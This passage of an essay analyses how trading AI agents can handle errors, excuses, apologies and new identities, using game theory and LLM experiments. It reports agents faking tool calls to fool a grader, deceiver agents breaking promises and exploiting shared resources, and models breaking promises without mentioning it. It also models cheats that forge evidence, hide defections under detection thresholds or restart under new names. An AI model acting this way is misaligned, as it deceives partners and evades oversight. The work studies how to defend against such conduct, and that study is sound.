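| Claims checked by FaithDetector (Yang and colleagues) | 0.13 | 0.61 |

Better evidence therefore allows a good deal more forgiveness, but these ceilings are optimistic. An incomplete review isn't always worthless, and Advani couldn't classify 17 per cent of the airline failures, some of which may also have been false successes. The last two rows are for single claims, but each report contained about six. If FaithDetector's errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm on about 12 per cent of completely honest reports. For a report with one false claim among six, the ceiling would be nearer 0.56.

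More importantly, none of these agents was trying to get past FaithDetector. A partner that knew A was using it could falsify the work record as well as the report. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into agents that expected a grader to inspect their records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### Forgiving up to the expected error rate

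Generous tit-for-tat ignores the pattern left by a partner that forges every day. In the freshness certificate example, 40 per cent of the certificates fail, so A logs about 40 defections in 100 days, while accidents would explain about five. If A kept count, it could limit its forgiveness to the number that accidents would explain.

*Maintaining Cooperation in Noisy Environments* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a strategy called DBS. Roughly, DBS builds a set of rules describing how its partner behaves, such as "cooperates after I cooperate". If the partner breaks a rule, DBS carries on as if the rule still held and watches the next few moves. It revises the rule only if the same deviation keeps happening. In a 2005 competition with 165 entries, where each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, the best version of DBS finished third. The two entries ahead of it each had helper programs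 that deliberately fed them points. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a later tournament of 176 strategies with 5 per cent noise, in which DBS had the highest median score.

DBS does well because most tournament strategies behave predictably, so accidents stand out. A cheat could exploit this by spacing out its defections so that no deviation recurs soon enough to change a rule.

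Keeping a running total of a partner's defections makes it useless for the partner to space them out. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) proposes a strategy called Longterm TFT that counts the partner's defections after its own cooperative moves. If there have been N such moves and the expected error rate is α, accidents should produce about αN defections, with a standard deviation of √[α(1 − α)N]. Longterm TFT plays tit-for-tat until it has cooperated five times. After that, it cooperates unconditionally as long as the count is less than two standard deviations above αN, and otherwise returns to tit-for-tat. Against 239 other strategies, it scored better than generous and contrite tit-for-tat, especially when noise was high.

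A cheat can hide inside the allowance of two standard deviations. The table shows how much room it has when α = 0.05.

| Rounds | Extra logged defections allowed | Share of rounds | Real defections hidden if β = 0 | Real defections hidden if β* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.4 | 4.4% | 4.6 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 1.4% | 14.5 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 43.6 | 0.4% | 45.9 | 125 |

The number of defections a cheat can get away with grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so their share of all rounds shrinks towards zero. This is the main attraction of statistical forgiveness. Over 1,000 rounds without forgery, if a cheat used its whole allowance, A would lose about 44 of the 2,000 points it could earn from full cooperation. In practice the cheat would have to defect slightly less often, because false alarms vary and aiming exactly at the limit would take it over about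 half the time.

Forgery widens the margin because many defections covered by forged evidence are never counted. If 60 per cent of forgeries pass, a cheat can hide nearly three times as many defections as it could without forging. If 90 per cent pass, it can defect on 87 days out of 100 and stay within the allowance. Once forgeries pass as often as honest work, counting gives no protection. The expected error rate also has to be right. Hutter suggests estimating it by comparing an agent's intended moves with its actual ones, which works for errors in acting but doesn't measure how often A misreads a file.

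A has too little data in a short relationship. In the first ten rounds, Hutter's rule overlooks up to two unprovoked defections. Even after 100 rounds with α = 0.05, about 3 per cent of honest partners will look guilty because they have exceeded the allowance through bad luck alone. Someone acting under a stolen name could push other honest partners over it.

Economists studied the same idea before it appeared in these tournaments. Roy Radner considered an employer who sees a worker's results but not the effort behind them. Under Radner's "review strategy," the employer adds up the results over a fixed period, allows a margin for bad luck, and punishes the worker for a while only if the total falls short. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) proves that such a relationship can come as close to full efficiency as desired if both sides are patient enough. *Monitoring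 Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (Radner, 1981) had already proved a similar result for long games of fixed length, as long as neither side pursues very small gains.

A fixed review period lets B cheat near the end. If A has logged only two defections by day 90 of a 100-day review, B can defect on several of the last ten days and still pass. A can make this harder by keeping the running total secret. *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) confirms that private records can sustain more outcomes than public ones, but finds that the advantage is small under fairly general conditions. As players become more patient, the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same rate whether the records are private or public.

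### When each side has different evidence

Secrecy also creates a problem when both sides judge each other. In what game theorists call private monitoring, each player has its own evidence of what the other did and cannot see the other's evidence. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014) describes such a game by the probabilities that neither player makes an error, that only one does, and that both do. Suppose A and B send each other good files every day, and each independently raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Both are right on about 90 per cent of days, and both are wrong on one day in 400. On the remaining 9.5 per cent, only one of them thinks it was cheated.

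This makes it hard to justify retaliating. Suppose A knows that B plays generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3, and then A logs a defection by B. B never defects without what it takes to be a reason, so the cause is probably an error. If A withholds its next file, it saves 1 but can expect to lose 1.9 when B responds, so A would do better not to retaliate. B would reason the same way in A's place, and if neither ever retaliates, both can defect without being punished. Contrite tit-for-tat doesn't help, because it needs a shared record of who was at fault.

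In *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki found a way around this by leaving each player indifferent between its two moves. In the donation game, A can make B indifferent by setting g exactly at the safe ceiling. This makes A's strategy an equalizer, so B doesn't need to guess what A saw. B loses nothing by following any particular rule, so it may as well follow A's. A is then indifferent too, and therefore willing to retaliate when the rule requires it. With α = 0.05 and no missed defections, two such players in an endless game set g to 0.65 and cooperate in 97 per cent of rounds.

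Unfortunately, a partner that is indifferent to cheating needs only a slight advantage to start. If A has set g at the ceiling for ordinary errors, forgery is profitable whenever it costs less than

c(β* − β)/(1 − α − β).

With β = 0.1 and β* = 0.6, B profits from any forgery that costs less than 0.59. If certificates cost 0.05 each, A would have to set g below 0.10 to deter forgery. If B used the same setting, A would then lose about 1.3 points more from each retaliation than it saved. A therefore has to be committed to retaliating in advance. Its owner could do this by fixing the rule in code instead of letting the language model decide each case.

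## Excuses, apologies and promises

Even a rule fixed in code has to specify what A does when B explains itself. On Tuesday evening, B might write that its export job crashed, that it is sorry, or that tomorrow's file will be good. Economists call such messages cheap talk because the sender can send them without giving anything up or committing to anything.

If A accepts the excuse, it cooperates on Wednesday despite having logged a defection, so accepting an excuse is a form of forgiveness. Suppose A forgives a third of defections without an excuse and accepts half of the excuses it receives for the rest. It then forgives two thirds of the defections of anyone who always sends an excuse, whether that is an unlucky partner or a cheat sending the same one. In general, accepting excuses raises A's forgiveness level from g to g + (1 − g)e for anyone who sends them, where e is the chance that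 A accepts one. In this example the level rises from 1/3 to 2/3, which is the safe ceiling for b = 3 and c = 1 in an endless game without errors.

An excuse would be useful evidence if cheats sent it less often than unlucky partners do. Suppose that half of the defections in A's log are accidents and that every unlucky partner sends an excuse. If only one cheat in ten also sent one, an excuse would raise the chance that the defection was an accident to 91 per cent. If every cheat sent one, the chance would stay at 50 per cent. A language model can write a plausible story about a crashed export job in seconds, or blame an impersonator, so A should expect cheats to send excuses too. Honest partners, meanwhile, don't always have an excuse to send. If A misread a good file from B, B may not know that there is anything to explain.

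Free messages can still carry information if a lie puts future trade at risk. *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009) describes a model by Silk, Kaldor and Boyd in which monkeys grunt to show peaceful intentions, and believe each other's grunts until one proves false. After a single lie, the liar loses every later peaceful meeting. With δ = 0.9, B's future trade with A is worth 18. If A would end the relationship over a false excuse, B shouldn't make one to save 1 unless the chance of exposure is below 1 in 18. Ohtsubo and Watanabe doubt that people can make such threats convincingly, because a victim who threatens to punish the next offence is letting this one go unpunished. A program with a fixed rule doesn't have that problem, but it still has to detect the false excuse.

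### Talk between two players

Free messages can also help when both players want the same thing. Two honest agents stuck retaliating against each other would both gain from returning to cooperation, and mainly need to agree on when. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested this in November 2026 in their games between copies of Gemma 3 12B, where the software reversed some moves. In half of the games, after choosing its move, each agent could write one sentence that its partner read before the next round. The prompt gave some agents neutral instructions, told others to be benevolent and care about the partner's payoff as much as their own, and told a third group to consider deceiving the partner when that served their interests.

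With messages, neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection 22 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as without them. In one game, two neutral agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting that round but hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. Neutral agents broke 1.1 per cent of their promises to cooperate, benevolent agents broke none, and agents with the deceptive instructions broke 84 per cent.

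Deceivers did poorly in this game. They averaged 1.69 points a round against neutral agents, while neutral agents averaged 2.33 with each other. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the average payoffs to model a population in which more successful types spread. Deceivers died out when agents could send messages. Without messages, a population of deceivers was stable in 26 per cent of the payoff tables resampled from the games. Benevolent agents usually won when there were messages, but they weren't very cooperative. They averaged 1.90 points a round with each other, compared with the 3 they would have earned by cooperating steadily.

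Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared promises that deceivers broke deliberately with promises that failed only because of software errors. A classifier that read the messages scored 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5, and one that read the agents' private reasoning did no better than guessing, so a deceiver's excuses would have been hard to judge from the text alone. A classifier that used the model's internal activations separated the two kinds of broken promise perfectly, although the data included only 25 accidents. A model's operator might therefore be able to verify an excuse that a trading partner can't.

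Models also break promises without being told to deceive. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that frontier models broke public promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios on average. In games with two possible moves, they took more than 70 per cent of their opportunities to profit from breaking a promise, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking one. Those games lasted one round, so the models had no future trade to lose.

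*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) found that in ten-round games between small open-weight models, messages made play steadier in 71 of 96 comparisons and less steady in five. This is limited evidence that talking helps, because models that consistently defect also play steadily.

### When nobody can shut out the liar

Tirapongprasert and colleagues got the opposite result in a public goods game. Four agents shared a supply of apples and chose each round between harvesting and cleaning. Harvesters split the apples, and cleaners got nothing that round. Too much waste reduced the supply of apples. Eight units of waste built up each round and each cleaner removed four, so the group needed two cleaners to keep the waste from growing.

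The table shows average payoffs per round when one deceiver joined three other agents.

| Other three agents | Messages allowed | Deceiver's payoff | Payoff of each other agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 |

The deceiver's payoff nearly doubled among benevolent agents and doubled among neutral ones when the agents could talk. In 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested, the deceiver told the others that it would clean. The others cleaned more often than in games without talking, and the deceiver took most of the benefit.

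The other agents could see that the deceiver kept harvesting, because each agent's prompt listed what every other agent had done in earlier rounds. But they had no way to punish only the deceiver. An agent that stops cleaning lets waste build up for all four, including itself. In the two-player game, an agent that stops cooperating withholds its help only from the liar. A lie there gains a round or two of cooperation before the partner stops believing it, whereas in the public goods game the deceiver went on sharing the benefits after its record had contradicted its promises.

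The same difference would matter to A and B. If they exchange files directly, A can ignore B's excuses and withhold its next file. If twenty firms put their files into a common pool, A can only punish B by depriving the other eighteen as well, so as long as A contributes, its forgiveness level towards B is effectively 1. To punish B alone, the pool would need a way to exclude it. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others, since the two games also differed in size and payoffs, and no version of the public goods game let agents exclude a member.

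### What an apology has to cost

When A can't trust words, it can ask for something that a cheat would be unwilling to give. Ohtsubo and Watanabe set out the condition for this to work. Suppose the victim will end the relationship unless the offender pays an apology cost a. An exploiter who means to defect again gains only one more round of exploitation by staying. An honest partner who defected by accident regains all the cooperation that would have followed. The payment separates them if

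gain from one exploitation < a < value of all future cooperation.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, exploiting a partner once earns 3 and each round of mutual cooperation earns 2. At δ = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 18, so any price between 3 and 18 works. At δ = 0.6, future cooperation is worth only 3, so no price works.

A lower price for apologies is enough to deter a potential cheat that is merely self-interested. Ohtsubo and Watanabe's exploiter will never cooperate, so it would pay up to 3 for another free file. A self-interested B can also do the work, at a cost of 1, and will do so if each defection costs it more than 1 in apologies.

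The rest of this calculation is original. Suppose A plays generous tit-for-tat but always cooperates after a paid apology. If B doesn't pay, it can expect to lose δ(1 − g)b through A's retaliation, so it won't pay more than that to avoid it. The price must therefore satisfy

c < a < δ(1 − g)b.

A suitable price exists only if g is below the safe ceiling. An honest partner will pay less for guaranteed forgiveness if A often forgives without payment. In an endless game, A can charge between 1 and 2 at g = 1/3, but only between 1 and 1.2 at g = 0.6.

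Errors raise the minimum price of an apology to c/(1 − α − β), where α is the chance that B has to apologise for good work and β is the chance that B avoids paying for bad work. If α is 0.05 and forged evidence passes 60 per cent of the time, the minimum is 2.86c. B would pay that much only if A otherwise forgave less than 5 per cent of defections, so apologies can't make up for evidence that is too easy to forge.

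When the evidence is good enough, a payment does less damage than retaliation. If A withholds a file, B loses 3 and A saves 1, so together they lose 2. If B pays A 1.5, the pair loses nothing. If two honest agents with α = 0.05 pay each other 1.5 after every false alarm instead of retaliating, each averages 2 a round, compared with 1.82 for generous tit-for-tat at g = 1/3.

A now profits from accusing B. It could complain every day about good files, and B would still rather pay 1.5 than risk losing 2. One remedy is to make B give up the money without giving it to A. A then gains nothing from a false accusation, and two honest agents still average about 1.93 a round.

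Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested this kind of wasted cost on people. In their third experiment, 42 Japanese students each learned that an anonymous partner, who was in fact fictitious, had kept 800 of 1,000 yen and given them 200. Every student then received the same handwritten apology. Half believed the partner had paid the experimenter 500 yen to send it, and half believed it was free. Students rated the expensive apology as more sincere. Seven of the 21 who got the free apology sent a complaint, compared with one of the 21 who got the expensive one, and that student wrote that the partner wouldn't really pay.

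The evidence that costly apologies work better than free ones is weaker in repeated games. Ohtsubo and Watanabe review three experiments with such games. One found that free apologies did little to restore trust. Another found that they helped slightly and that costly ones helped more. The third found that free apologies helped and that the size of the cost made no significant difference. Ohtsubo and Higuchi, in *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, distinguish believing an apology from acting on it. A victim may believe an apology but still find the relationship too risky, or doubt it but carry on because the trade is valuable.

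### Apologies in evolving populations

A payment that makes honesty the better choice for B may not protect apologisers from every rival strategy. Han, Pereira and colleagues simulated 100 players in a donation game in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, with b = 2, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and 5 per cent of moves going wrong. Apologisers paid their partner 2 after defecting by mistake and stopped playing with anyone who defected and didn't pay. The population consisted of apologisers 23 per cent of the time, and 48 per cent of the time it consisted of players who defected and never apologised but accepted apologies from others.

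Han and colleagues then let apologisers ask for an agreement before the first round. Arranging it reduced their payoff by 1, and a player who defected without apologising owed a penalty of 2.5. Apologisers who used agreements dominated the population 75 per cent of the time. The penalty matters because a defector can otherwise avoid the loss attached to an apology by not apologising. Between software agents, somebody would have to be able to collect the penalty.

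In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) varied the price of an apology, with b = 2, c = 1 and a penalty of 4 for breaking the agreement. A free apology had the same effect as forgiveness without an apology. When the price was above zero but below c, players who defected and apologised every round took over, and there was less cooperation than when nobody apologised. Apologisers did best when the price was between c and the penalty. The lower limit is the same as in the calculation for A and B, because a player who can apologise for less than c still gains by skipping the work.

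When players could choose how large an apology to offer and to demand, demanding a larger apology than they would offer was always a bad strategy. Two players who did this would reject each other's apologies after an honest mistake.

An apology can require giving up fewer points if fake apologies sometimes fail. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, studied players who cooperate until a partner defects, then defect forever unless they receive a convincing apology. One defection against a cooperator gained a player 1 point, games lasted 20 rounds on average, and 1 per cent of moves went wrong. If 95 per cent of fake apologies were convincing, apologisers were most likely to take over when each apology required giving up 0.4 points. If 90 per cent were convincing, the best value they tested was 0.2 points. When fakes failed more often than that, requiring apologisers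 to give up any points made them less successful. Fakers have to apologise after every defection, so even a small chance of failure each time soon loses them their partner's cooperation, while honest players rarely need to apologise.

### What commercial models do after apologising

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate after apologising. It paired each of four commercial models (Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) with itself. The prompt stated how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each agent decided whether to apologise, read the other's message and then chose its next move. Of the 8,640 records, 8,160 were with free apologies. In some of these, the prompt also described an earlier round and who had apologised after it.

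The table shows how often each agent cooperated after a free apology.

| Model | Apologiser, after it alone had defected | Its partner | Apologiser, after both had defected | Its partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini usually cooperated after apologising, but they apologised after almost every defection, so there are few cases without an apology to compare. After defecting alone, Claude cooperated 73 per cent of the time when it had apologised and 41 per cent when it hadn't. Mistral showed the reverse after mutual defection, cooperating 49 per cent of the time with an apology and 94 per cent without one. A purchasing agent that learned to trust apologies from Claude would therefore badly misjudge Mistral.

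Mistral also apologised after its partner had exploited it. In the 30 such trials with no earlier history, both agents apologised and then both defected. After defecting alone, Claude apologised about 70 per cent of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but 23 per cent if only Claude had.

In the other 480 records, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points. The next table covers the 30 trials per model in which only the apologiser had defected. All four models apologised every time.

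| Model | Apologies with a payment | Average payment | Both cooperated after a paid apology | Both cooperated after an unpaid apology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | Only one case |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | No cases |

Gemini's results fit the theory best. It cooperated after every apology, paid or not, but its partner cooperated every time Gemini had paid and only four times out of 22 when it hadn't. Claude's results count against the theory. Mistral always paid and then cooperated in 18 of 30 trials, but its partner cooperated in only one. After mutual defection, Mistral again paid every time, and 21 of 30 trials ended in mutual defection. The models chose when to pay, so Ufeoshi and colleagues treat all these patterns as associations and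 don't claim that payment caused cooperation.

The payments weren't a full test of costly apologies, either, because the experiment ended after the next move and the transferred points changed only what the prompt displayed. Even if the points had counted, the payments wouldn't always have offset the benefit of exploiting a cooperator, which saved 2 penalty points in two versions of the game and 5 in the third. The average payments were above 2 points, but none was above 5.

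Some broken promises may have been misunderstandings. The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, but Claude sometimes proposed "cooperating" by having both agents choose Option A, and then chose it. A partner that read only the friendly wording would have expected cooperation, but it could have predicted the defection by checking the proposed option against the payoffs.

The partners' readiness to accept free apologies is a risk in itself. In an endless game without errors, the highest safe rates of forgiveness for the three versions are 67 per cent, 75 per cent and zero. Claude's partner, another copy of Claude, cooperated after 76 per cent of free apologies from an agent that had just exploited it. That figure pools the three versions, but if a partner forgave at this rate in each of them, a cheat could defect every day, apologise every evening and earn more than an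 honest agent.

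## New names and many names

An agent that cheats A doesn't need to apologise if it can change its name, because it can return as a new customer. What it gains by doing so depends on how A treats strangers.

### How the welcome limits strictness

Let s be the probability that A cooperates with a newcomer, and let k be what a new name costs B. After defecting, B can keep its old name and expect help worth gb in the next round, or pay k for a new name and expect sb − k. B will choose the larger amount, so A's effective forgiveness level is

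max(g, s − k/b).

Suppose A forgives 20 per cent of defections (g = 0.2) and welcomes every newcomer, and taking a new name lowers a player's payoff by 0.3. With b = 3, A's effective forgiveness level is 0.9. Cutting g to zero wouldn't change that level and would only prolong quarrels with honest partners who keep their names.

To deter B, the effective level must not exceed the safe ceiling, 1 − c/(δb). If g is already below the ceiling, this requires

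k + (1 − s)b ≥ c/δ.

The left side is B's total loss from starting again, which is the price of the name plus the help B can expect to lose by being a stranger. The table shows the lowest price that deters B when b = 3 and c = 1.

| Chance that A helps a newcomer, s | δ = 1 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 1.40 |
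| 2/3 | 0 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In an endless game, A can cooperate with every newcomer if a new name costs at least c. If names are free, A can safely cooperate with newcomers at most two thirds of the time (s ≤ 2/3). False alarms make a good name less valuable, so they lower this limit slightly, to 0.63 when α = 0.05 and g = 1/3.

An honest newcomer loses 1 point on average whether it pays a fee of 1 or faces a one-in-three chance of being refused a file worth 3. The fee goes to whoever collects it, so no points are lost overall. But when A withholds a file from a newcomer B, B loses 3 points and A saves only 1. Refusing one in three newcomers therefore wastes an average of two thirds of a point per newcomer.

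Feldman and Chuang derived the same price in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* for plain tit-for-tat players who welcome every stranger. Their whitewasher always defects and takes a new name after every round. Tit-for-tat resists whitewashers only if a name costs more than (T − R)/δ, which is c/δ in the donation game. A committed defector will keep buying names as long as they cost less than b, but it would do better by trading honestly once the price exceeds c/δ.

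Their result for free names is stricter than the two-thirds limit. When tit-for-tat players cooperated with strangers with any fixed probability s above zero, whitewashers could invade. The results differ because plain tit-for-tat treats a refusal as a defection and retaliates, so two honest strangers can end up retaliating against each other forever. In the donation game they average s(b − c) a round, while a whitewasher averages sb. If honest newcomers instead accept a refusal as normal for strangers, they lose only the first file and then earn b − c a round. Whitewashers then gain nothing as long as s is within the ceiling.

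Shared records create a similar difficulty. Feldman and Chuang also modelled players who help anyone known to have helped somebody in the last round, and who help strangers with probability p. Whitewashers won whenever p was one half or more, although that threshold depends on how many players start with good records. A lower p could keep whitewashers out, but the remaining players' average payoff fell in proportion to p, because anyone who refused a stranger got a bad record too.

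### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick asked whether a large market could avoid mistreating honest newcomers. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. After every round, a fixed share of players leave and the same number of newcomers replace them. Anyone can look up the full history of any name, but new names are free. Each pair plays a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so under full cooperation each player earns 1 per round.

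If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and hardly anyone would defect. When players can change names freely, a rule-breaker can return as a newcomer. Threatening to defect against everyone after any defection would not solve this, because one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation across the whole market, as with the contagion strategy.

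In the workable arrangement, newcomers cooperate when they meet veterans, and veterans sometimes defect. A newcomer that accepts this becomes a veteran in the next round. If few players leave each round, veterans need to defect in only about half of these meetings, which matches the safe ceiling of one half for b = 2 and c = 1.

Compared with full cooperation, each player loses about half a unit over its time in the market. If 10 per cent of players leave each round, a player stays for ten rounds on average, and its average payoff per round falls from 1 to about 0.95. With 1 per cent turnover, it falls only to 0.995. Players that stay only briefly lose more, because they pay dues and leave before they can collect any. At 10 per cent turnover, an honest player that leaves after one round has an expected payoff of about −0.05, so it would have done better to stay away.

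Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional errors, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one that penalizes newcomers, even though penalizing people who have done nothing wrong seems wasteful. Veterans must earn enough more than newcomers that nobody wants to defect and start again under a new name. The most efficient way to create that gap is for veterans to defect against newcomers, because veterans then gain some of what newcomers lose. Having newcomers trade only small amounts at first is less efficient because both sides lose the value of the larger trades.

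The players could require dues from newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected. In a small group, that could spare many newcomers. But if 1,000 players each defect by mistake 1 per cent of the time, only about one round in 23,000 would pass without a defection.

Instead of refusing a newcomer outright, an agent can impose dues by making the newcomer go first. In an online market for trading cards that Friedman and Resnick mention, a trader with no record had to send a card first and hope the veteran would reciprocate. A could ask the same of B, and send its own file only after receiving B's.

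An entry fee avoids the waste but causes trouble when players differ in wealth. Suppose 10 per cent of players leave each round, and a rich player values money one hundredth as much as a poor one. A fee of about 1.1 deters poor players from cheating, but deterring rich players takes a fee of about 111. Poor players can expect to earn at most 10 before they leave, so they won't pay 111. The same problem arises if some agents make much larger trades than others, because a fee that deters cheating on the largest trades can exceed everything a small trader would earn.

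Friedman and Resnick prefer names that their holders cannot replace. A trusted intermediary issues each person at most one special name for a given market. Ordinary free names still exist, but everyone defects against them, so an honest player has good reason to take the special one. For a player with such a name, k is in effect infinite, so A can welcome that player every time, and A's effective forgiveness level is g.

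The intermediary doesn't have to know who uses which name. B creates a new cryptographic key, disguises it by multiplying it by a random number, and sends it with a request signed under its real identity. The intermediary checks that B has never had a name for this market and signs the disguised key. B then removes the disguise and has the intermediary's valid signature on a key the intermediary has never seen. The intermediary could still guess B's new name by watching which name appears next, so B should wait a random time before using it.

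This limit on names is only as reliable as the intermediary's count of real identities. A person could borrow someone else's identity, though Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be reluctant to lend theirs. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the firm, since a firm can start as many copies of a program as it likes. Using one name for all online trade makes it harder to escape the consequences of bad conduct, but it also lets everyone link activities that an honest user may want to keep apart.

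### The case for trusting strangers

Treating a newcomer coldly can also end a relationship that would have been worth far more than the file A saved. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues argue in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (2011) that this risk favours generosity even towards people we probably won't meet again.

The simulations followed 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Half of the pairs played the prisoner's dilemma once, and the other half played it repeatedly. No agent knew which kind of game it was in, but each saw an imperfect clue. Agents that chose to cooperate played tit-for-tat, and the others always defected. In one set of simulations, agents used the clue to work out which kind of game was more likely, and their willingness to cooperate in apparently one-off games evolved.

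The table shows results with a benefit three times the cost.

| Chance that an apparently single game was really repeated | Average length of repeated games | Cooperation in apparently single games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 5 rounds | 87% |
| 16% | 10 rounds | 96% |
| 7% | 10 rounds | 47% |

A short calculation shows why. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperating in a single game loses 1. In a repeated game of n rounds, defecting at the start against a tit-for-tat player earns 3 instead of 2n. If the partner will reciprocate, cooperating is therefore better whenever the chance of repetition exceeds 1/(2n − 2). This threshold is 12.5 per cent for five rounds and 5.6 per cent for ten, and all three rows of the table are above the relevant threshold.

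Delton and colleagues got a similar result when they let the agents' beliefs evolve instead. The agents evolved to require very strong evidence before treating a game as single. They cooperated in about 60 per cent of games that really were single and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones.

However, these simulations assume that partners recognise each other in later rounds. A defector therefore loses the rest of the relationship, a loss it could avoid by taking a new name. The simulations support generosity when A doubts that it will meet B again, but not when A doubts that it would recognise B if they did meet.

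Even with free names, A may have a private reason to be generous to newcomers. Suppose refused newcomers go to another supplier and δ = 0.9. A gains 20 from an honest newcomer over the expected ten rounds and loses 1 to a whitewasher, so it benefits from welcoming strangers unless more than 20 in 21 are whitewashers. Every other supplier can make the same calculation, and if they all welcome strangers, whitewashing becomes worthwhile. The market then begins to resemble the anonymous one in which a few committed defectors destroy cooperation. Competition for new customers can undermine the dues that protect the market as a whole.

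### Cashing in a reputation

In the donation game, B saves the same amount by cheating no matter how good its reputation is, but in a real market, a trusted agent receives larger orders and has more to steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that can build up a reputation, take what customers have entrusted to it, and restart under a new name.

The agent's reputation has a level, which reflects how good its ratings are, and a maturity, which reflects how much evidence supports them. Both range from 0 to 1 and move gradually towards the agent's recent results. Customers give more business to agents that score highly on both. In the numerical examples, the amount of business is the square root of level times maturity, so an agent with a level of 0.9 gets 0.9 units of business if its maturity is also 0.9, but only 0.3 if its maturity is 0.1.

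In each period, the agent chooses between honest work and cheating. Honest work earns a fee of 6 per cent of the business, less the cost of doing the work well. Cheating takes 70 per cent of the business at once. The agent then pays a reset cost of 0.05 and starts again with a level and maturity of 0.01.

A better reputation raises both the fees that the agent would lose and the amount that it can take. Gatta and colleagues solve the case in which reputation changes so slowly that the agent can treat it as fixed. Let θ be the share of business that a cheat can take and f the fee for honest work. A discount factor δ measures how much the agent values the next period relative to this one. Without a deposit, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if

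θ(1 − δ) > f.

At δ = 0.9 the left side is 0.07, above the fee of 0.06, so a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. At δ = 0.95 the left side is 0.035, and a better reputation makes cheating less attractive. The table applies their solution at δ = 0.9. The gain from cheating includes the reset cost and the small income from starting again.

| Business the agent's reputation attracts | Value of present and future fees | Gain from cheating |
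| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The agent stays honest until its reputation attracts about 0.45 units of business, after which it does better by cheating. A customer who took its long honest record as proof of good character would trust it most just when cheating had become worthwhile. This pattern need not hold when reputations change quickly: in the numerical solutions of the full model, the temptation to cheat then rose with reputation in some places and fell in others.

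A deposit can reduce the temptation. Gatta and colleagues have the agent lock up a stake in proportion to its business, and lose it if it cheats. Let K be the reset cost, v the largest amount of business the agent can attract, and a the cost of locking up one unit of money for one period. If the agent cared only about the current period and good work cost nothing extra, the stake would have to be at least this share of its business:

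(θ − f − K/v)/(1 − a).

With a = 0.03 and v = 1, the threshold is 61 per cent. An agent that values future fees needs a much smaller deposit. In the slow-changing case at δ = 0.9, a deposit of about 8 per cent is enough to make honesty the better choice at every level of business. Most of the deterrence comes from the prospect of losing future fees, so a deposit this small would not stop an agent that planned to leave the market.

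Stakes also burden honest agents, who must lock up money they could use elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that stay honest, a higher stake never increases the effort put into good work and may reduce it. They suggest setting the stake no higher than deterrence requires. Paying interest on the deposit would lower its cost to honest agents.

They also compare forcing a cheat to start again with letting it keep its name and part of its record. Cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the cheat had to start again. Because every defection in the model is deliberate, the model includes the harm of leaving a cheat's record partly intact, but not the benefit of sparing an honest agent whose software crashed.

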